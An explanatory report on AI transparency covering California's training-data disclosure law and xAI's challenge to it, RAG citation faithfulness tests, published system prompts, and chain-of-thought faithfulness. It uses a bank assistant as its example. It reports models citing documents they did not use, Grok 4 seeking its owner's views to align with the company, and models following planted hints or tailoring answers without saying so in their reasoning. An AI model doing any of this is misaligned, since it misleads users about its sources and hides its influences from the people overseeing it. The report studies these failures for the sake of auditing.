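Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles refused on March 4, 2026, to suspend the law. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove that the law violated its free speech rights or was otherwise unconstitutional. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and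 Bernal has paused the main case until the Ninth Circuit rules. Developers must continue to publish the summaries in the meantime.

California's best defense is that a few general sentences satisfy the law. Pressing this argument weakens xAI's trade secret claim, but it also makes the law less useful to anyone who wants to look up a dataset. If California instead required dataset names and versions, the bank would have something to search for, but xAI's claim would be much harder to dismiss. If the state wins on its present arguments, the ruling would therefore protect the kind of disclosure that OpenAI and Anthropic have already made.

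### Competition, lawsuits, cost and penalties

Developers became more secretive about training data as competition grew. In *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), Open Future notes that OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but nothing comparable for GPT-4, by which time it had serious rivals. Competition is a plausible explanation, because the choice and proportions of sources affect a model's performance, and a competitor could copy them.

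Fear of helping rivals does not explain every omission. No company in the index adequately disclosed what share of a test's questions appeared in its training data, though that figure would give a rival nothing to copy. The companies may simply worry that a high figure would discredit their own test scores.

The risk of lawsuits explains more of the pattern. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and copyright owners could use a published list of sources to check whether they may have grounds for another claim. Wu (2025), in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, reports that Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, urged California's lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is most specific about the company's own models and vaguest about material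 that belongs to others.

The best grades fit this explanation too. The Apertus team avoided data with restrictive licenses and Bria reports using only licensed data, so both had little to fear from publishing a list. But such developers also have fewer secrets to protect, so the two motives can't be distinguished from the grades. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, also name the two motives, competitive advantage and liability, together.

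Cost is a poor explanation for limited disclosure by the largest companies. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration in Poland, completed the EU form, and Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can do this without strain, well-funded laboratories can too. Their argument is convincing for what a developer already knows about its data, but less so for the data's history, since outside researchers had to map Olmo 3's ancestry by hand even though its release was fully public.

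Many fields on Hugging Face are probably blank because of the effort needed to fill them in. Someone who uploads a small fine-tuned model has few competitors and is an unlikely target for a lawsuit, so has little reason to withhold information. But filling in a section on limitations takes an hour and brings no reward.

The best evidence on penalties comes from Europe, where the same duty applied for a year without them. Five months into that year, the six best-known developers had published no summaries, and four months after it ended, all six had. Other things also changed, including the number of models on the market, but OpenAI's summary of July 29 suggests that the deadline mattered. The threat of a fine did not produce specific answers. Getting them may depend on whether the AI Office accepts a list of categories in the field for websites.

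The size of the fine also matters. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine of 3 percent is $300 million, a fifth of what Anthropic paid in the settlement over the books. Such a company might reasonably decide to publish a vague summary and risk the fine rather than risk a settlement of that size. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would equal the settlement.

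Customers may be a stronger influence than either law. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than those selling to the public, and the three highest scorers all sold mainly to businesses. Businesses have contracts to negotiate and auditors to satisfy, so they have reason to ask what they are buying. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see nothing to gain from a high one.

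The open developers show that a team can publish a full and specific summary if it chooses its data with publication in mind. IBM's score of 95 points is some evidence that ordinary commercial developers can do this too. Neither example shows that a company could trace the origin of everything in a collection it has been adding to for a decade, with material from partners, users and earlier models. Such a company could still publish the names it has. It could mark the remaining entries as unknown or withheld, as CISA's rules already require for software.

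## Whether answers come from the documents supplied

The bank wrote the fee schedule and the account terms in its document store, so it can list every page with a version and a date without anyone else's disclosure. The assistant can cite these pages, for instance by adding "[fee schedule, p. 2]" after the fee of 2.5 percent. The model may have produced that figure from its weights and added the citation because the schedule happened to agree, but a customer who sees the citation will assume that the fee came from the schedule. Nobody could tell where the figure came from until the bank raised the fee and the assistant kept giving the old one with the same citation.

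A company may be liable for its chatbot's mistakes. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) cites Air Canada, which was held liable for false information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares.

### Support and cause

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the practice of retrieving documents and adding them to a model's context. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set out two standards for citations in RAG answers. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement. If a model answers from memory and then cites a document that supports the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

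Researchers tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, would cite a document that did not support its answer. After the model had answered a question with citations, they copied a few words of a cited statement into a document that did not support it, and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when they had chosen it at random, 57 percent when it was relevant but the first answer had not cited it, and 55 percent when the first answer had cited it for something else.

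The figure of 55 percent may be inflated. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models and added a control, in which the model received the same documents without the copied words. If the first answer already cites a document, the model will cite it again in the control, so a high rate after the alteration does not show that the copied words caused the citation. Documents that the first answer did not cite provide a fair test because their citation rate in the control is zero. For these documents, adding the copied words led to a citation in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 3 percent on a set based on web pages. Three search agents built from the same model did no better, although their developers had trained them further by rewarding correct answers.

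In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added only four words of that sentence to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

The answer itself may still have come from the article. Copying words in this way shows that a model chooses citations partly by matching words, which is a different fault from answering from memory. The internal workings of one model suggest why its citations can be wrong or missing even when its answers come from the documents. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) copied internal values between runs of Llama-3.1-8B to find which affect its citations. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in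 the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. When they strengthened the components involved by 20 percent, the model supplied more than 90 percent of the citations it had previously omitted, and its answers hardly changed. They conclude that the process that produces citations can run alongside the one that produces answers without depending on it.

### Changing a value and asking again

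To learn where the answer came from, a tester can edit the document, as in the earlier example of the 4 percent fee. Suppose that the bank's document store includes a page of company history, which says that the bank opened its Leeds branch in 1974. The same date appears on public websites, so the model may have learned it in training. The test then has five steps:

1. Ask the assistant when the Leeds branch opened. It answers "1974" and cites the history page.
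2. Check that 1974 appears in the retrieved passages but not in the question.
3. Replace 1974 with 1978 everywhere in those passages, including their titles.
4. Ask the same question again, with the edited passages in the context.
5. Compare the dates. If the assistant now says 1978, it used the documents. If it still says 1974, it used its memory, because no passage contains that date any more. If it gives both dates or neither, discard the case.

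Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) call this counterfactual value substitution in *Cited but Unused*. Its advantage is that the answer itself shows which value the model used, so nobody has to guess what happened inside the model.

The instruction about titles comes from an early mistake, when the researchers edited only the body of each passage. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the true year when its text said 2029, so they wrongly counted a model that copied the year from the heading as using memory. After they corrected this and excluded questions that contained the value, one model's measured rate of using memory fell from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. Older experiments that swap names or dates may overstate the use of memory for the same reason.

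### How often small models used memory

Abbas and colleagues applied the test to six open models, with 800 questions per condition. Their main results come from ASQA, a set of factual questions that need longer answers, and each model received five retrieved passages per question. The table covers claims with a value they could edit and for which the test gave a clear result.

| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory | Share citing a source: from memory | Share citing a source: from passages |
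|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited a source for remembered claims about as often as for claims from the passages. In one case, the edited passages dated the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037, the true date, and cited two of those passages. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a citation about whether the model used the document.

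Within the Qwen family, larger models used memory more often, though the small differences among the three largest could be due to chance. Model family matters at least as much as size. Llama 3.1 used memory nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size, and more often than a Qwen model almost twice its size.

The rates also depend on how far the tester moves the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
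|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably behaving well, so the tests with larger changes partly measure good judgment. The test with the smallest change is the best guide for the bank, because its fees move by a fraction of a percentage point and always look plausible.

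In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the edited date but flagged it as doubtful, which is more useful than simply choosing one date. When passages gave 2029 as the year the television series *Jersey Shore* ended, it repeated the year but added that the dates seemed unusually high. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the documents. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3 to 20 percent. The other five models almost never gave such answers.

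The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was also higher with four worked examples in the prompt (12.6 percent) than with none (5.4 percent). The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference. Between 19 and 24 percent of cases gave no clear result, and these could differ from the rest. The test also works only when there is a number to edit. About 70 percent of the answers on ASQA contained one, but only 17 and 22 percent did on two other sets of questions, where the rates were 4.5 and 2.4 percent on very few cases. Three people judged 120 of the answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority vote matched the labels 83 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned answers that repeated a false date, which the judges tended to attribute to the model's memory.

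All six models are small by current standards. If reliance on memory keeps rising with size, the models behind commercial assistants would answer from memory more often, but the experiment does not test this.

### Why checking for support fails

Tools that check citations usually have a second model judge whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support identifies claims that a model made from memory. They scored the checker by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a true case above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three alternatives were hardly better.

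They attribute this to how models choose citations, since a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with its answer. This argument is convincing for ordinary use. If the schedule says 2.5 percent and the model recalls 2.5 percent, even a perfect checker will approve the citation. However, the argument does not explain their experimental result, because the edited passages contradicted every remembered claim. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage lacked the remembered value in all 35 cases, and a program that only compared numbers would have found every one. The experiment thus shows that these checkers are bad at noticing a wrong date, but the argument about ordinary use is a better reason not to rely on them.

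Context attribution methods instead remove parts of the context and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. ContextCite, a well-known example, removes random combinations of passages and fits a simple formula to the results. With 64 removals per claim, it scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. Removal is a poor test here for the same reason it failed on the capital of France.

The best of the ten methods that Abbas and colleagues tested compares how strongly the model predicts only the disputed word or number with and without the passages. It scored 0.79 on average. In practice, the disputed number would not be marked in advance, so the detector would have to scan every number in the answer. When it did so on Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

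Even this method mostly detects whether the model could have answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. Among the claims it could already answer, the detector's score was only 0.65. The bank most needs to know where the answer came from for these claims, because the model can recall a fee only if it has learned it.

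### One flag in five

A detector with a respectable score can still produce mostly false alarms, because claims from memory are uncommon. Suppose that 8 percent of an assistant's claims come from memory, and that a detector catches 70 percent of them while also flagging 25 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 claims:

- 80 come from memory, and the detector flags 56 of them.
- 920 come from the documents, and the detector flags 230 of them.
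- Of the 286 flags, 56 are right, which is 19.6 percent, or about one in five.

The share of the same detector's flags that would be right depends heavily on how common memory use is. At the lowest rate Abbas and colleagues measured, 1.2 percent, only 3 percent of the flags would be right, compared with 34 percent at their highest rate, 15.7 percent.

Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of each kind of error. If missing a claim from memory costs *c* times as much as a false alarm, flagging reduces the total cost only when the share of correct flags is above

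1 / (1 + *c*)

If both errors are equally bad, at least half of the flags must be right. Abbas and colleagues' detector reached at most 45 percent on any model. If missing a claim is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 17 percent, and the detector in the example just passes. A bank might well accept that ratio, since a false alarm takes an employee a minute to check against the fee schedule, while a wrong fee may lead to a complaint. The unflagged claims would also be somewhat safer, because only 24 of those 714 come from memory, or 3.4 percent instead of 8. The detector still could not support a statement that a particular answer came from the bank's documents.

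### When memory and document agree

Value substitution deliberately makes the supplied document disagree with the model's weights. Usually they don't disagree, because the schedule lists 2.5 percent and the weights may hold the same figure. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) searched inside the model for a sign that could help tell the two sources apart when they agree.

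Yu and colleagues gave Wikipedia passages to nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Half of the passages came from before March 2017, and they treated these as part of the training data. They ran each model with and without each passage and measured how the model's internal values changed. A classifier could use these changes to tell the older passages from the newer ones, with AUROC scores from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based only on how well the model predicted the text scored 0.60 at best.

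The signal indicates what the model probably saw in training, but Yu and colleagues stress that it does not show which source produced an answer. A model may answer from a supplied passage even if it also learned that passage in training. It may also answer from memory when the passage is new, because it learned the same fact elsewhere. A model that shows no signal may still be using its memory in a way the method misses.

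The classifier may also be detecting the age of an article instead of its presence in the training data, which is itself hard to establish. The newer passages date from after February 2018, but the models appeared years later, so developers could have trained them on both groups. On another collection of Wikipedia text, the scores were at chance, between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how that collection separates its two groups.

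Brink and colleagues avoided the problem of labels by making only one source available for each answer. They first tested whether a model could name people, places and other things from Wikipedia without help. When it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it, and when it could not, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal values to tell recalling from reading. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1.0 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages reached about 0.66, so the wording gave some clues but far from enough to match that result.

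When a model could have used either source, their classifier attributed 87.1 percent of the answers to the passage. This is encouraging for the bank, but nobody can check the figure without independent labels, which don't exist for such answers. In another test, they inserted the correct answer into an unrelated passage, where it could not serve as evidence, and the classifier's score fell to 0.72. The classifier evidently reacts in part to the answer's presence in the context, which could inflate the 87.1 percent.

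Both methods require access to the model's internal values. The bank could use these methods on an open model it runs itself, but not on one it rents from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

It may not need them, since editing the schedule already shows which source would prevail if the two differed.

### The effect of wording and length

The answer can change with small details of the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated a 2023 experiment on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt makes a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. A model that answers "London" has followed the context, and one that answers "Warsaw" has used its memory.

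Changing only the wording of the question changed the share of answers that came from memory by up to 80 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, and by up to 95 in its full results. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when asked a plain question, but gave it 95 percent of the time when completing a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Both prompts contained the same false statement.

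Other influences were less consistent. Larger models generally used memory more, in line with Abbas and colleagues' results. Post-training reduced memory use in the Qwen3 models by 13 points on average but raised it by 21 points in one version of Mistral's Ministral models. When Fouilhé and colleagues placed a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, one older model followed the statement 93 percent of the time, up from 29 percent, while some newer models became much less likely to follow it. Only a longer, coherent passage supporting the false statement had a consistent effect, making all 31 models more likely to follow the context.

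The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to the bank's assistant, because Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text to continue, without the formatting that chat assistants use, and cut each answer off after ten tokens. The practical lesson still applies: testing only one phrasing of each question is a poor way to predict how the assistant will respond to customers, who phrase the same question in many ways.

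Whether a model uses a supplied fact also depends on the length of the context and the fact's position in it. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, inserted increasing amounts of irrelevant text around a passage that contradicted what the model had learned. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both returned to their learned answers more often as the context grew. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, found that six models, including GPT-4o, used the beginning of the supplied text more than the end, even when the text had only 50 short sentences. A model is therefore more likely to miss a fee at the bottom of a long list of account terms than the same fee in a short passage.

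Tao and colleagues also measured how much of a free-form answer the supplied text supports. The share reached 70 to 75 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only about 55 percent for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The rest of each answer came from the model's memory or inferences. The supported part may also include remembered facts that match the text, so the documents' actual contribution could be smaller.

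### Results for commercial models

The larger commercial models almost always follow a document when it is the only one supplied. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a one-sentence false statement before each of 450 factual questions, most of them about films, books and music. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. Without the statement, the models could answer only about half of these questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct answer of their own to override. But in a variant that reminded the models of their earlier answers, GPT-5.5 followed the statement just as often whether or not its earlier answer was correct.

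The models switched less often when they had already answered. When the contradicting statement came after the model's own answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 switched about 85 percent of the time, and only about 71 percent of the time for the best-known facts. If a chat assistant answers a customer's question about a fee from memory and the customer then asks it to check, the earlier answer may interfere with a correct reading of the schedule.

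Instructions had the largest effect. In a test on 100 of the facts, all three models adopted the false answer every time when told to use only the document. When shown the same statement but told to use their own knowledge, they adopted it 6 to 12 percent of the time.

Jeripity Venkata uses these differences to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models kept their remembered answers about 47 percent of the time, whereas in 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models followed the document about 96 percent of the time. Longpre's team had swapped one name for another in existing passages, leaving details that still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer. The explanation is plausible, but the two teams also tested different models, and Jeripity Venkata did not test it by varying the quality of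 the passages.

Results are less uniform on more demanding material. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, a Gemini model and two open models on 86 questions about health, psychology and economics that all five could reliably answer. For each question, they had another model write a realistic document supporting a wrong answer. The five models usually adopted the document's answer, although GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to what they had learned more often than the others.

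Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. The most common failure was to follow the wrong document without comment. Gemini and the open models sometimes mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but not in the answer, and chat products often hide that reasoning. If the bank's document store contained last year's fee schedule by mistake, the assistant would probably quote the old fee without a warning, even if its weights held the newer one.

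Memory can also affect which documents reach the model. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tested AI agents on financial research and recorded how each one found the web pages it opened. Of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open, 26.7 percent were on sites that no earlier search had returned, such as the US securities regulator's. The model had recalled the addresses. The share was about half as large for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, and below 5 percent for every other system. Recalled addresses failed more often, because some did not exist and some sites blocked automated visits. An inventory that lists "live web search" would not show that the model chooses some of its sources from memory.

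None of these experiments measures how often a leading commercial model gives a remembered value and cites a document for it. Jeripity Venkata's figures suggest that this is rare when the context is one blunt sentence. Abbas and colleagues' results suggest that it is more common in larger models when the context is several retrieved passages and the answer is longer. The bank's assistant works under conditions like those Abbas and colleagues tested, but its model is closer to the ones Jeripity Venkata tested, so neither result shows how often the assistant does this.

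### What the bank can declare

The bank can measure the rate itself by altering the fee figures in a test copy of the document store and repeating its questions about them. This also works on a rented model, because it doesn't require the weights or internal values. The changes should be small and plausible, and the questions should be in customers' own words. The bank should also include long conversations and questions that the assistant has already answered.

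Suppose the bank runs 300 such tests and the assistant gives the edited figure every time. If the true rate of answering from memory were 1 percent, the chance of a perfect result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The bank could then say with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1 percent for questions of this kind. It would have to repeat the tests after any change to the base model or the system prompt, since either could alter the result.

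It could also add an instruction to answer only from the documents. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that commercial models will follow it, at least in simple cases. But the assistant will then repeat errors in the documents more faithfully, and may leave out sound advice that the documents don't contain, such as declining the cash machine's currency conversion.

With such tests, the entry for the document store could include more than a list of files, such as how many edited figures the assistant followed, with the date, the model version and the wording of the instruction. The entry would cover only facts that appear in the store. There may be no document to edit for the advice about currency conversion, and finding the training texts behind it is a separate and harder task.

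To confirm the figure, an outside auditor would need a test copy of the assistant with documents that the auditor can edit. Reading the bank's documents or the assistant's citations would not be enough. The bank can provide the test copy without revealing anything about how the developer trained the base model.

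## Whether published prompts and tool lists explain behavior

A system prompt and a set of tool descriptions are short enough to read in full, unlike training data. If the bank published its two pages of instructions and the description of its search tool, customers could check whether it had told the assistant to promote a particular account. But they would still know only what the bank had asked the assistant to do. In July 2025, Grok 4, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, did something that nobody appears to have asked it to do, and outsiders could read its instructions while looking for the cause.

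### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI unveiled Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Within two days, users had noticed that it often looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that the news site TechCrunch saw the same thing with questions about immigration and abortion. The news agency AFP saw it with a question about colonizing Mars, as it reported in *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025). A question about the best type of mango did not set it off.

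Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict and told it to answer in one word. Grok displays a version of its reasoning, which included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

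The simplest explanation was that Grok had been instructed to follow Musk. Willison asked it for its system prompt and the full instructions for its search tool, and it supplied both.

| Declared input | Relevant content | Mention of Musk |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, identity | "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" | None |
| System prompt, controversial questions | Search for sources that represent all parties | None |
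| System prompt, style | Make politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | None |
| Search tool instructions | How to search the web and X | None |

These inputs allowed Grok to search Musk's posts but included no instruction to do so. The line about all parties arguably counted against relying on one man's opinions. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that Musk owns xAI and often looked for his opinion when asked for its own. xAI gave much the same account on July 15, in a statement that Willison reproduced. xAI said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model would reason that an AI has no opinions but, knowing that xAI had made it, would look for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

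On this account, the behavior depended on two things that came from training. One was the knowledge that Musk owns xAI. Grok can't have found this on the web in Willison's test, because its first search already contained Musk's name. The other was a tendency to substitute its owner's opinion for its own. The explanation is plausible but not proven, because neither Willison nor xAI reported deleting "built by xAI" from the prompt and asking again, which would have been the most direct test.

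The user's wording mattered too. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments on both sides, despite the one-word limit. The system prompt and tools were the same in both cases.

### How the published prompt helped

Access to the prompt let Willison show, two days after the launch, that a secret instruction to agree with Musk was unlikely. Without the prompt, people would have gone on suspecting one. Willison had little other evidence, since xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) did not appear until August 20.

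xAI could also respond quickly by editing the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that by July 13 xAI had added a comment to the prompt, saying that it did not want Grok to form preferences from its developers' public statements and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later it added a line requiring answers to come from "your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

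A separate change dealt with a related fault in how Grok answered questions about its surname. It has none, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The new instructions told it not to search the web or X for information about its own identity. The inventory entry "web search" was accurate, but a reader could not tell from it that Grok would use the tool to look itself up.

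xAI said that the new lines had reduced both problems, though it published no rates from before and after. If they worked, then Grok's searches for Musk's views did depend on the system prompt, in the sense that a different prompt would have prevented them. But nobody could have found this cause by reading the original prompt, because the cause was a missing sentence. An inventory can list every instruction a developer wrote, but it can't list all the instructions that would have changed an answer if someone had thought to write them.

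### What publication leaves out

xAI and Anthropic both publish system prompts for their chatbots. xAI began in May 2025, after an unauthorized change to the prompt had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of an article from The Verge, describes the two companies as among the only major developers that did so at the time. xAI keeps the text in a public folder on the code-sharing site GitHub. For ChatGPT and Gemini, readers can turn to unofficial collections such as *System Prompts Leaks*, which contain instructions that users say they extracted from the products.

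Neither a published prompt nor one extracted by a user is certain to match what the model receives. In July 2025 xAI blamed a series of antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a prompt that described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found no such text in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was updating the public folder by hand, which he called inadequate. He was also cautious about a prompt that a user had extracted from Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, because Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web.

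Even an exact copy of the system prompt leaves out other influences on an answer. It may omit tool descriptions, as the prompt Anthropic published for an earlier model did. Many chat products also keep a memory of notes about each user from past conversations and add it to the context. These notes differ for every user, so no public document can contain them, though a product could show each user their own.

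A published prompt also doesn't show which model received it. If the bank's supplier sent easy questions to a cheaper model, the bank's inventory would name the wrong base model for those answers, and the published prompt would look the same. The prompt doesn't show safety filters either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards, and Fable's include separate programs that block certain requests about biology and computer security. If those programs blocked a request that Mythos answered, neither the weights nor the prompt would explain the difference.

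### Asking the model what it used

Outsiders learned about Grok's searches because Grok displayed them along with its reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text were a complete record, it would show the inputs the model used for each answer, including those that no inventory lists.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment that gave reason for doubt. In 2023, researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, but never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they argued for that answer in detail.

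In 2025 Anthropic researchers extended this method to models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They inserted a hint pointing to one of the answers and, where it changed the model's answer, checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Later papers summarize the results differently. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) says the models acknowledged the hint less than 20 percent of the time, while *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gives rates as low as 25 percent for some kinds of hint.

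Young repeated the test on 12 open models and compared the reasoning with the final answer. In 10,506 cases the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

People who saw only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. This matters for the bank because its customers see the assistant's answer but probably not its reasoning. However, the method is crude because Young searched for keywords such as "professor", which may appear in reasoning that merely repeats the question. Some of the wrong answers may also have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint.

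A newer study, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026), covers more capable models and controls for such mistakes. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could usually answer without help. It planted a wrong answer using either a simple hint, which stated the letter in a tag beside the question, or a complex hint, which gave a small calculation for working out the letter. One such calculation is (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23, D is 3 and A counts as 0. The sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

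All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and often without acknowledging them. GPT-5.5 silently gave the planted answer 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. For two open models, the difference was only 3 points. With complex hints, the difference fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but nearly always wrote out the calculation.

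The usual explanation is that a model can copy a letter without writing anything down, but must work through a harder problem in text. Dhoot and colleagues could not rule out that the models were just less likely to follow a hint once they had reasoned about it openly. They also found that models often wrote out calculations they could have done silently, so some of this openness is only habit. If the usual explanation is right, it is discouraging for the bank, because recalling a fee from memory is more like copying a letter than doing a calculation.

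It helps to separate two quantities in these results:

silent reliance = share of hints followed × share of those that the reasoning omits

A model that follows 50 percent of hints and omits 40 percent of those from its reasoning relies on a hint without mentioning it in 20 percent of cases. So does a model that follows 25 percent and omits 80 percent. An auditor who reads their reasoning will find 60 percent of the hints that influenced the first model but only 20 percent of those that influenced the second. In the study by Dhoot and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often and had an average omission rate, while GPT-5.5 had the highest omission rate and followed hints moderately often.

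### When the information comes from a tool

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the bank's. They gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, then asked for help with a question that those preferences might affect. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. They put the same preference information either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

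When an answer matched the user's preference, the reasoning of all 15 models was less likely to mention a decision to tailor the answer if the information about the preference had come from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning was also less likely to mention such a decision when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. The bank's assistant gets the fee schedule through retrieval, which is similar to getting it from a tool, although a model may treat a fee differently from a political preference.

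Gema and colleagues then tried to fix this with a system prompt that told the model to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. The prompt narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between the two channels on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because silent tailoring to information in the user's message increased. The bank can tell its assistant to declare its sources but can't assume the declarations will be complete.

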